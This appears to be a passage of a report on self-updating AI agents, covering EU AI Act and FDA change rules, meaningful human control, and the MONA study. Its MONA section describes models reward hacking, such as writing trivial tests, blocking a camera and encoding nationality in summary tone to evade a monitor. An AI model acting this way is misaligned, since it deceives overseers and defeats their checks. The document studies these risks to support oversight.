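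Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a triage agent. It reads the nurse's notes and vital signs for each arriving adult and assigns an urgency level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). At 2:00 every night, an LLM judge compares the day's levels with what happened to the patients, and an updater rewrites the triage rules for the morning. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that supplies the agent is its provider, and the hospital that uses it is its deployer.

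### High-risk systems and the new dates

The AI Act's strictest duties for high-risk systems apply to two groups. The first is systems whose intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The list also includes emergency patient triage. The second group is systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where product safety law requires an outside assessment of the product. Many medical devices fall into this group. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), draft guidelines interpret the product route broadly, so it may cover more software than companies had assumed.

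The triage agent probably qualifies by both routes. The shop's refund agent almost certainly doesn't qualify by either, so the duties below wouldn't apply to it.

They don't apply to the hospital yet either. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since publication.

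Under the amendments, a system in both groups follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the recital that explains the dates doesn't cover such systems, so a cautious hospital would plan for December 2027. The Commission can also limit individual duties where product law already gives equal protection, and has until August 2027 to specify these cases. Some of the articles below may therefore not apply to the triage agent in full.

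### Oversight, logs and feedback loops

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

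These powers mostly concern either a single output or the whole system. A nurse can move one patient from level 4 to level 2, or switch the agent off. A triage rule falls between the two because it affects every patient who matches it. Article 14 doesn't mention rules, and it doesn't require human approval of a new rule or a way to restore the old one. A lawyer could argue that nurses can't "duly monitor" an agent if nobody tells them its rules changed overnight. That reading seems reasonable, but the article requires only oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider could argue for less.

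The first paragraph of Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The second requires logs that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", the legal term for a change that triggers a new assessment (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Each night's edit to the triage rules is an obvious candidate for this log, although the article doesn't expressly require the log to include the old and new wording, which an investigator would want.

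Article 15(4) deals with systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. As artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. In the hospital, this could happen as follows:

1. The agent starts giving level 4 to older patients with vague symptoms.
2. They wait for hours, and some go home before a doctor has examined them.
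3. The hospital's records show no emergency for these patients, because nobody looked for one.
4. The judge counts the low urgency levels as correct, and the updater strengthens the rule.

The paragraph fits this case well because the error affects one group. It less clearly covers a learned error that harms all patients equally, because it refers to "possibly biased outputs". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies wider legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

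### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines how these rules apply to systems that change. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and the series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. As it explains, the definition in Article 3(23) combines three conditions, which can be written as:

substantial = U ∧ (C ∨ P)

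- U means that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment.
- C means that the change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight.
- P means that it alters the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

The symbol ∨ means "or", so an unplanned edit is not substantial if it affects neither compliance nor purpose. A planned edit isn't substantial either, because U is false.

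Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer goes on using the system. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which DATUREX reproduces, adds that the assessment must have covered these changes, so a provider can't avoid a new assessment just by stating in a manual that the rules may change.

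CERRE notes that under the EU's general product rules, when a change requires a new assessment, the company doesn't have to redo tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected.

### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration has a more detailed format for such changes, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them together. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new submission, even if they would normally need one.

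The FDA makes non-binding recommendations for change control plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, guidance it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that generally keep the device within its intended use. The description also states whether software or people will implement each change, and whether all devices will get the same change. The triage agent's edits would be automatic and local, so fifty hospitals could soon each have different rules.

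In the modification protocol, the manufacturer explains how it will make and test each change. The protocol covers the data, retraining, performance evaluation and release of the update. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance, and a change that fails them doesn't go ahead. For the triage agent, the protocol would specify the test patients, the maximum number of urgent cases the agent may miss, and how nurses learn about a new rule.

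The impact assessment compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits and risks, including bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The combined effect matters in triage because two edits that are each safe alone could together move the same patient down two levels.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before section 515C existed. In its 2021 action plan for medical AI, the FDA noted that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. Because the software has a narrow task, its authorisation is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat an agent that can write any rule.

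### One night's edits at the hospital

A plan for the triage agent might allow the updater to adjust certain numerical limits within fixed ranges and to add abbreviations to a glossary that the agent uses to read nurses' notes. Every edit would also have to pass the plan's tests. The table applies this invented plan to edits the updater might propose.

| Proposed edit | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
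| Treat a heart rate above 121 as urgent, instead of above 120 | Inside the plan | The plan allows any limit from 115 to 125 |
| Read "SOB" as "shortness of breath" | Inside the plan | The plan allows new glossary entries |
| Treat a heart rate above 130 as urgent | Fresh review | The limit is outside the permitted range |
| Give level 4 to people under 40 with chest pain | Fresh review | It lowers the urgency of a whole group in a way the plan doesn't describe |
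| Apply the rules to children | Fresh review | The assessment covered adults only |
| Order blood tests while patients wait | Fresh review | It gives the agent a new function |
| Lower the pass mark for future edits | Fresh review | It changes the plan's own safeguards |
| Remember that the cardiac ward is full until Thursday | Unclear | It may be ordinary information or a new triage rule |

"Fresh review" means that the agent can't use the edit until someone decides whether it needs a new assessment or submission. In the US, a change to most lower-risk devices generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or makes a major change to the intended use.

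The fixed range for the heart-rate limit is important. If the plan only restricted each edit to a change of one beat, the limit could rise from 120 to 150 in thirty nights without any edit breaking the rule. Writing x₀ for the assessed limit and xₙ for the limit after n nights, the plan needs

|xₙ − x₀| ≤ 5

as well as any restriction on the difference between one night and the next. CERRE raises the same concern about small updates that together amount to a substantial modification, and suggests that regulators could require a periodic reassessment, though it warns of the extra burden.

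Nightly changes also need stricter tests than yearly ones. Suppose the plan requires the agent to recognise all 299 urgent patients in a test. A version that misses one urgent patient in a hundred would pass about 5% of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. With one update a year, the hospital might accept that risk. If the updater proposed a version this bad every night, and each test used new patients, about 18 bad versions would pass in a year. Reducing that to one would take about 590 urgent test patients per night. Reusing the same patients would save work, but the loop could gradually fit its rules to them.

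### Where the law is unclear

Neither Article 3(23) nor Article 43(4) mentions prompts or memory. CERRE proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that can affect compliance, including "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities", new tools and altered safety thresholds. It also describes a retailer that adjusts the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off in a recruitment tool through the vendor's settings page, which may shift the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. A rewritten triage rule is similar, so a provider would be unwise to assume that an edit doesn't count because the model is unchanged. But CERRE's list is a proposal, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

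Memory is harder to classify. A note that a ward is full looks like information about the world, which any hospital system has to update. But if the agent responds by giving heart patients lower urgency levels, the note works as a rule. The most sensible test is probably how an edit affects patients' urgency levels, wherever the agent stores it. The law doesn't clearly require this test, so a provider could try to avoid assessments by moving its rules into a file called "memory".

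It is also uncertain whether an agent that rewrites text "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 43(4). Recital 128 describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits the triage agent well, but recitals only help to interpret the law. If the exception for learning systems doesn't apply, the provider could still argue that it had foreseen the change, as Article 3(23) allows. The FDA's guidance is similarly hard to apply, because its protocol covers retraining in detail and the triage agent's model is never retrained.

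The word "affected" is also a problem, because almost any useful triage edit affects accuracy, which is one of the requirements, even if the edit improves it. CERRE suggests asking whether a change affects performance significantly. Until the Commission sets a threshold, a provider has a good reason to include every kind of edit it expects in the first assessment.

It is also unclear who is responsible. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. At the hospital, the vendor wrote the updater, the hospital's patients supplied the data, and no person wrote the new rule. CERRE finds the Act poorly suited to a related problem, where an agent takes on a high-risk purpose that nobody chose for it. An example would be a general office assistant that began ranking patients. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's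 draft guidelines extend the high-risk rules to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, but this doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent takes on such a purpose without instructions.

Under the grace period for older systems, a provider that puts the first unit of a model on the market before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. It is also unclear whether a year of nightly rule changes would count as a significant change.

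Finally, a plan covers only one product, even when a hospital connects that product to others. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risks of surgery and passes its scores to other systems, which advise on anaesthetics and detect when patients get worse. The provider updates the first system within its plan, and its scores improve for elderly patients. But the other systems' providers tested them with the old scores, so the alarm for deteriorating patients may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. If the triage agent changes its rules, any software that uses its urgency levels could become less reliable in the same way.

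### Moving the judgment to the limits

When changes are authorised in advance, people still exercise judgment, but over the limits on change rather than each change. This helps the hospital, where nobody could properly review new triage rules between 2:00 and the start of the morning shift. Doctors, statisticians and lawyers can spend weeks on the permitted ranges and the tests before the agent goes into use. But they have to judge future edits without seeing them or the patients they will affect.

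In the US, the FDA authorises the limits. In the EU, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, so "authorised in advance" can mean that a company has approved its own plan. The triage agent would normally face an outside assessor because it is a medical device, but a CV-sorting agent would not. CERRE notes that providers choose how broad to make the scope of the first assessment. A broad scope means fewer assessments later, so a provider that assesses itself has an obvious temptation to define the scope broadly.

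The main objection is that nobody can list in advance what an open-ended rule writer will write. The triage updater might write "When the waiting room is full, patients who walked in can wait." No list would have included that rule, and it could affect half the department's patients. The FDA's preference for a limited number of specific changes also suggests that it would not authorise a plan covering "any improvement to the rules".

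Supporters of these plans can reply that existing plans don't list every outcome either. A manufacturer can't predict the new weights when it retrains a neural network, so it describes the kind of change, the procedure and the performance the result must reach. The same approach could work for written rules. AutoSpec, for instance, revises safety rules using only four kinds of edit, although nobody knows beforehand which conditions the edits will involve.

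This reply is convincing for structured rules, where a program can confirm that a heart-rate limit is between 115 and 125. But free-form sentences are as hard for a program to sort here as the shop's notes about refunds. Retraining is also more contained in one respect, because a retrained image classifier normally still takes in images and chooses from the same labels, whereas one new sentence can give an agent a different job.

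Test thresholds alone can't fill this gap, because they protect only the patients represented in the tests. If the test set contains no one with a rare heart condition, a rule that harms such people can pass the tests every night. A plan for the triage agent therefore needs to limit the kinds of edit the updater can make as well as set test thresholds, which means removing most of the updater's freedom to write prose.

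To find out how much the hospital would lose by this, the vendor could run the updater for a few months without letting its edits take effect, then count how many of the useful ones were changes to numbers or glossary entries. A plan could cover those changes, but if most of the useful edits were new sentences about new groups of patients, the hospital would still have nearly as many edits to review as before.

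## Whether operators keep meaningful control: the arguments

Limits set in advance let people decide what an agent may become, but people disagree about whether that amounts to control over what it does. The debate began with weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 argued that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining the phrase. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control has to mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

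Campaigners and several governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had defined it properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, noted that neither policymakers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what it meant, and proposed one that covers self-driving cars and other machines as well as weapons.

### Tracking and tracing

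Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's philosophical theory of responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who can't step outside to help someone fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions for machines, both of which a system must meet.

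The first condition is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts changed, the behaviour would have to change to match. Good results alone are not enough. In one of their examples, a program tells wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake, but it does so by detecting snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

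The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must both understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognize that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both parts of the condition. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends harm.

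Neither condition requires good intentions. A commander who knowingly uses a crude autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty. An operator could likewise have full control over an agent that cheats its customers.

### The two conditions in the shop

Changing one of the shop's reasons tests whether the loop tracks them. Suppose the shop limits refunds to 30 days because the manufacturer takes goods back for 30 days, and the manufacturer then cuts this to 14. A manager who wrote the rules would shorten the limit. The loop wouldn't, because the judge grades how well each conversation solved the customer's problem, and the manufacturer's terms don't affect those grades. The rules can also change when nobody's reasons have. If the shop switches to a more lenient judge model, the updater gets different grades and may write different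 rules.

The manager can fix the first failure by adding the new terms to the judge's instructions. The updater would then presumably shorten the limit. A self-updating loop can therefore track human reasons, but mainly those that someone has written into the judge's instructions or into fixed limits around the agent. The rules reflect the shop's other concerns only by chance.

An agent with a refund habit responds to human reasons, those of customers who want their money back, but this doesn't meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control. They require a system to track the *relevant* reasons. They accept that people can disagree about which those are, but few shops would agree that a refund policy should follow the wishes of whoever asks for a refund. The tracing condition also rules this case out, because a system that responds to somebody's reasons, without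 any responsible person understanding and endorsing how it works, resembles a person acting under manipulation.

Tracing can fail in the shop the same way it can with the weapon. The developer knows that the updater can write almost any rule, but considers refunds the manager's responsibility. The manager accepts that responsibility, but thinks the agent still follows the policy from January. This gap is fairly easy to close, since somebody only has to explain the loop to the manager. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should check an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, and that designers should make that check feasible.

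### The case that control survives

A person can control an outcome without being present at each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow for control from far away, long beforehand and through a machine. In a self-updating loop, people choose the goal, write the judge's instructions and set the limits. Even under Lin and colleagues' strict definition of a self-evolving agent, designers may set safety guardrails and limit the range of possible changes while the loop runs by itself.

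Engineers call this kind of arrangement supervisory control. In a chemical plant, operators choose a target temperature and alarm limits, and a controller adjusts the valves. Nobody concludes that the operators have lost control of the plant. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard account, which Thomas Sheridan developed for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. The supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the results for the next plan.

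Automated correction might improve tracking. If the refund rule is unfair to people with leaking kettles, the loop can fix it before the next customer writes in, while a manager might get to it next month. An automated judge also applies the same instructions to the two-hundredth conversation as to the first, whereas people who approve many requests in a row get less careful. In Anthropic's permission experiment, an automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers refused.

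That experiment only partly supports the argument. A dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, but deciding whether a refund rule suits a particular shop takes knowledge that the judge may not have. Consistency also helps less when the judge is wrong. Three tired managers will make different mistakes, and a colleague may notice one of them, but a judge that overlooks the cost of refunds will do so in every conversation.

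### The case that it does not

The comparison with a plant leaves out that a self-updating loop takes over most of the supervisor's five functions in addition to doing the work. An ordinary controller leaves those functions to a person.

| Function | Autopilot | Self-updating loop with no approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the goal and the limits | Person | Person |
| Teach the machine | Person | Person at first, then the updater |
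| Monitor its work | Person | LLM judge |
| Intervene when it goes wrong | Person | The updater, by changing the rules |
| Learn for the next plan | Person | The updater |

Only planning is left to a person, who may do it once and never return to it. Park and colleagues found a less extreme version in Reddit discussions among developers who use coding agents. These developers concentrated on planning, passed some supervision to other agents, and turned guidance they kept repeating into reusable material. But people still do more than plan. When the researchers observed 19 experienced developers, the stages of supervision they identified included reviewing the agent's work, teaching it and fixing things by hand.

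A plant's performance is also easier to judge than an agent's. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that Sheridan's framework was meant for physical systems with a clear ground truth. A thermometer can be faulty, but everyone agrees on what it should measure. An LLM judge's grade for "good service" stands in for a mix of reasons the shop has never fully written down, and a loop that optimises against that grade can make the judge's errors worse.

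Baum and colleagues' distinction between proximal and distal reasons helps explain which reasons get lost. Proximal reasons concern the action at hand, such as braking now, while distal reasons are broader plans and values, such as getting home safely instead of quickly. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still drive in a way its owner would reject. A judge that reads one conversation at a time is well placed to assess proximal reasons, but badly placed to assess whether the shop treats similar customers alike or can afford its own policy, because neither shows up in a single conversation.

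Rules can also add up to a policy that nobody chose. Suppose that over six months the updater writes three sensible edits, each in response to a real conversation that got a bad grade. Defective items now qualify for a refund within 60 days, "stopped working" counts as a defect, and regular customers don't have to send a photo. Together, these edits let any regular customer use a kettle for eight weeks and get the money back by saying that it stopped working. The manager might not find out until the refunds show up in the shop's accounts.

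### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) presents the best-known version of this argument. It starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes how it behaves. An operator who uses the machine as described takes on responsibility for it, and the manufacturer is to blame if it behaves differently. This arrangement fails when a machine changes its own rules during use, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

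Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since delivery. The building's owner only switched it on. Matthias adds that such errors aren't defects in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Society then has to either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

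The refund agent fits this description closely, but Matthias concedes that people can inspect and correct a learning system at any time if it stores what it learns as explicit symbols, such as written rules. Neural networks instead store it in numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A rule set in plain English is closer to the symbolic kind, so the gap should be narrower for the refund agent than for an agent that retrains its weights. It doesn't disappear, because the model that reads the rules is itself a neural network and a rule's wording doesn't always show its effect.

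Matthias recognises that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons as well as in principle. His example is a cancer-detection system for rural areas without a specialist. Requiring a specialist to check every result would solve the problem of responsibility, but if a specialist were available, nobody would need the system. Shops that automate correction because no manager has time to do it are in a similar position. Matthias also lists the computer that runs a nuclear power plant among the machines that no person can control in real time, which somewhat weakens the plant as an example for people who think operators keep control.

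### Replies to Matthias

Some critics deny that responsibility requires control. Johnson (2014) summarises several of their arguments in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini point to practices such as strict liability, where the law makes people pay for harm they couldn't prevent. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that answering for risky products is part of an engineer's profession. Asaro examines how existing law on defective products and on acting through others could extend to machines that learn.

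Johnson replies that a responsibility gap would result from human choices. People would have to build and accept machines that nobody understands or controls, and then also accept that nobody answers for them. The first choice doesn't force the second. She treats responsibility as a relationship in which someone owes an explanation to others who are entitled to ask for it, and people negotiate these relationships while they develop a technology. For the shop, this makes "the agent changed its own rules" a poor excuse, because somebody chose to let edits go live without approval.

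Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too many responsible people instead of too few. On his view, someone must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but the parents may ask what happened, and he owes them an answer.

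Kiener then imagines a self-driving car whose software sometimes misclassifies a brief gap in fog as clear weather and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software error nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, and both the engineer and the owner must answer for it. Sharing the responsibility doesn't excuse either of them. In the shop, the same would apply to the developer of the updater, the person who wrote the judge's instructions and the manager who let the loop run.

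These replies deal well with the claim that nobody is responsible. They do much less to show that operators have control, since most of them separate responsibility from control. The lorry driver must answer for something he could not have prevented. A customer who is unfairly refused may get an apology from three people, none of whom could have stopped the rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for more. Tracing, as they define it, requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the bad outcome, not just someone to blame afterwards.

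### Moving control up a level

Baum and colleagues defend a middle position. They agree that nobody can usefully review each action of a busy agent. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head approved every reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she looked only at monthly patterns, she would learn about a breach of confidentiality too late.

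They propose that the operator exercise control before the agent acts, through a "normative agenda", a structured set of rules, constraints and values that also states when the agent must stop and ask her. The agent works within the agenda, and she then inspects its records and refines the agenda for the next round. They argue that this can count as human oversight under the EU's AI Act. It adds to intervention during the work rather than replacing it, because the agent must still hand over to her when the agenda requires it.

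The idea resembles ordinary management, in which a manager sets goals and reviews results without constantly supervising an employee, but Baum and colleagues explain why the comparison is incomplete. An employee picks up unwritten expectations from coworkers, and a manager who suspects a misunderstanding can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. An agent has no such background, and talking to it may not change how it behaves, so the agenda has to state the broader reasons explicitly from the start.

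This position is harder to apply to a self-updating loop. In Baum and colleagues' design, a person inspects the results and refines the agenda, but a self-updating loop automates both steps. If the updater can rewrite the agenda, the loop operates at that higher level too, and the operator's control has to move up again, to the judge's instructions and the limits on what the updater may change. Some systems already automate revision of the judge as well, so operators can't assume that a human level will always remain above the machine, and somebody has to reserve one deliberately.

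Control at that level requires at least three things of the people who hold it.

**The judge needs a named owner.** This person must know what the judge rewards, have the authority to change it, and accept responsibility for its effects. This is the tracing condition applied to the judge instead of the agent. In the shop, the refunds manager would be a better owner than the developer, because the judge should mostly reflect the manager's reasons. The owner also has to revisit the judge's instructions when those reasons change, as with the manufacturer's return period.

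**The owner has to notice when the judge is wrong.** The owner can't tell this from the judge's own scores and needs other evidence, such as refund totals, complaints or conversations they grade themselves. The owner also needs the skill to recognise a problem. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight depends on. A manager who hasn't handled a difficult customer for two years may no longer see what is wrong with a transcript. This weakens the hope that handing lower-level work to the loop will help people do better work at the higher level.

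**The owner has to be able to act in time.** *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the general point: involving a person doesn't make that person effective against systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives a useful dividing line. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, that is "notification rather than control". For a bad rule, the requirement is roughly

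time to notice + time to decide + time to undo < time until the harm is unacceptable

If a bad refund rule costs the shop $200 a day and the shop can absorb $1,000, it has five days to catch the problem. A weekly report may come too late, but a daily refund total leaves enough time. At the hospital, a triage rule that sends heart patients to the back of the queue may do unacceptable harm within an hour. No report is fast enough, so people can control that risk only by preventing the rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest keeping self-driving cars and cyclists in separate lanes if the cars can't cope safely with cyclists.

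The middle position is the most convincing of the three, but it makes control depend on the operator. The same software could be under meaningful control at one organization but not at another, depending on whether anyone there meets these requirements.

### Approval instead of outcomes: MONA

People at the higher level must also decide what the loop learns from. Most of the loops in this report keep a change because later results improve. A loop could instead keep a change because an overseer, looking ahead, thinks it is a good idea. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tested a version of this at Google DeepMind. MONA trains a model's weights instead of editing text rules, so its results apply to rule sets only by analogy.

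Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards

An agent can therefore learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to make a later score easier to get. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. With MONA, the agent instead maximises

reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer's approval is a prediction of how useful the step will be, made without seeing the outcome. Later rewards no longer count towards an earlier step, so training gives the agent no incentive to prepare a trick unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer.

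They compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered.
- **Assessing loans.** The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time.
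- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box, but the agent could block its view with one box and score twice.

Ordinary training produced reward hacking in all three systems. The coding model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its faulty programs could pass. The box-pushing agent blocked the camera. The loan model never mentioned nationality, but encoded it in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 favourably, but warned that the margin was extremely low for an English teacher with identical figures. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

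MONA prevented the hacking in each setting. The coding model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests, and the loan model decided about as well as it could without using nationality.

Both methods used the same scores for each step and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier steps. This matters to operators who hope that step feedback will keep an agent honest, because the agents with ordinary training received it too and still cheated. In another test, the researchers based approval of a loan summary on what happened when a fixed copy of the model used it to make a decision. The hacking came back because approval once again depended on the outcome.

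An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, and it won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. In the grid world, an agent that looked only one step ahead needed fairly accurate approval to finish the task, and with less accurate approval it had to look further ahead. The researchers considered better monitoring sufficient for the systems of early 2025 and didn't recommend MONA for them.

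The evidence also has limits. A fourth experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce the expected collusion. MONA doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as writing a program that just contains the expected answers, and an agent can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer. Most importantly for the question of human control, the approval came from language models in the first two settings and a calculated function in the third, not from people. The experiments show that approval can work better than outcomes as feedback, but not that a busy manager could provide it.

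For text rules, the closest equivalent would be a manager who accepts a rule because its reasoning makes sense, before seeing how it affects the satisfaction score. A manager who saw the score first might accept a rule that nobody has a good reason for. But ignoring results would be a mistake, because in PROCTOR six patches passed every check of their wording and then made the agent worse. A sensible compromise, which Farquhar and colleagues didn't test, would be to require the manager's approval for every rule, however good its results, and let bad results block a rule the manager has approved.

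*AskALCF* (2026) describes a similar loop for an agent that helps people use a supercomputing centre. Experts correct how the agent handles requests and write down their reasons, which lead to limited changes in the agent's diagnostic rules, its stored knowledge and the judge's instructions. A change goes forward only if it improves the cases it was meant to fix and a set of control cases stays stable. Human reviewers keep authority over everything that reaches users. The experts' reasons reach the judge as well as the agent, a connection the shop's loop lacked when the manufacturer changed its terms.
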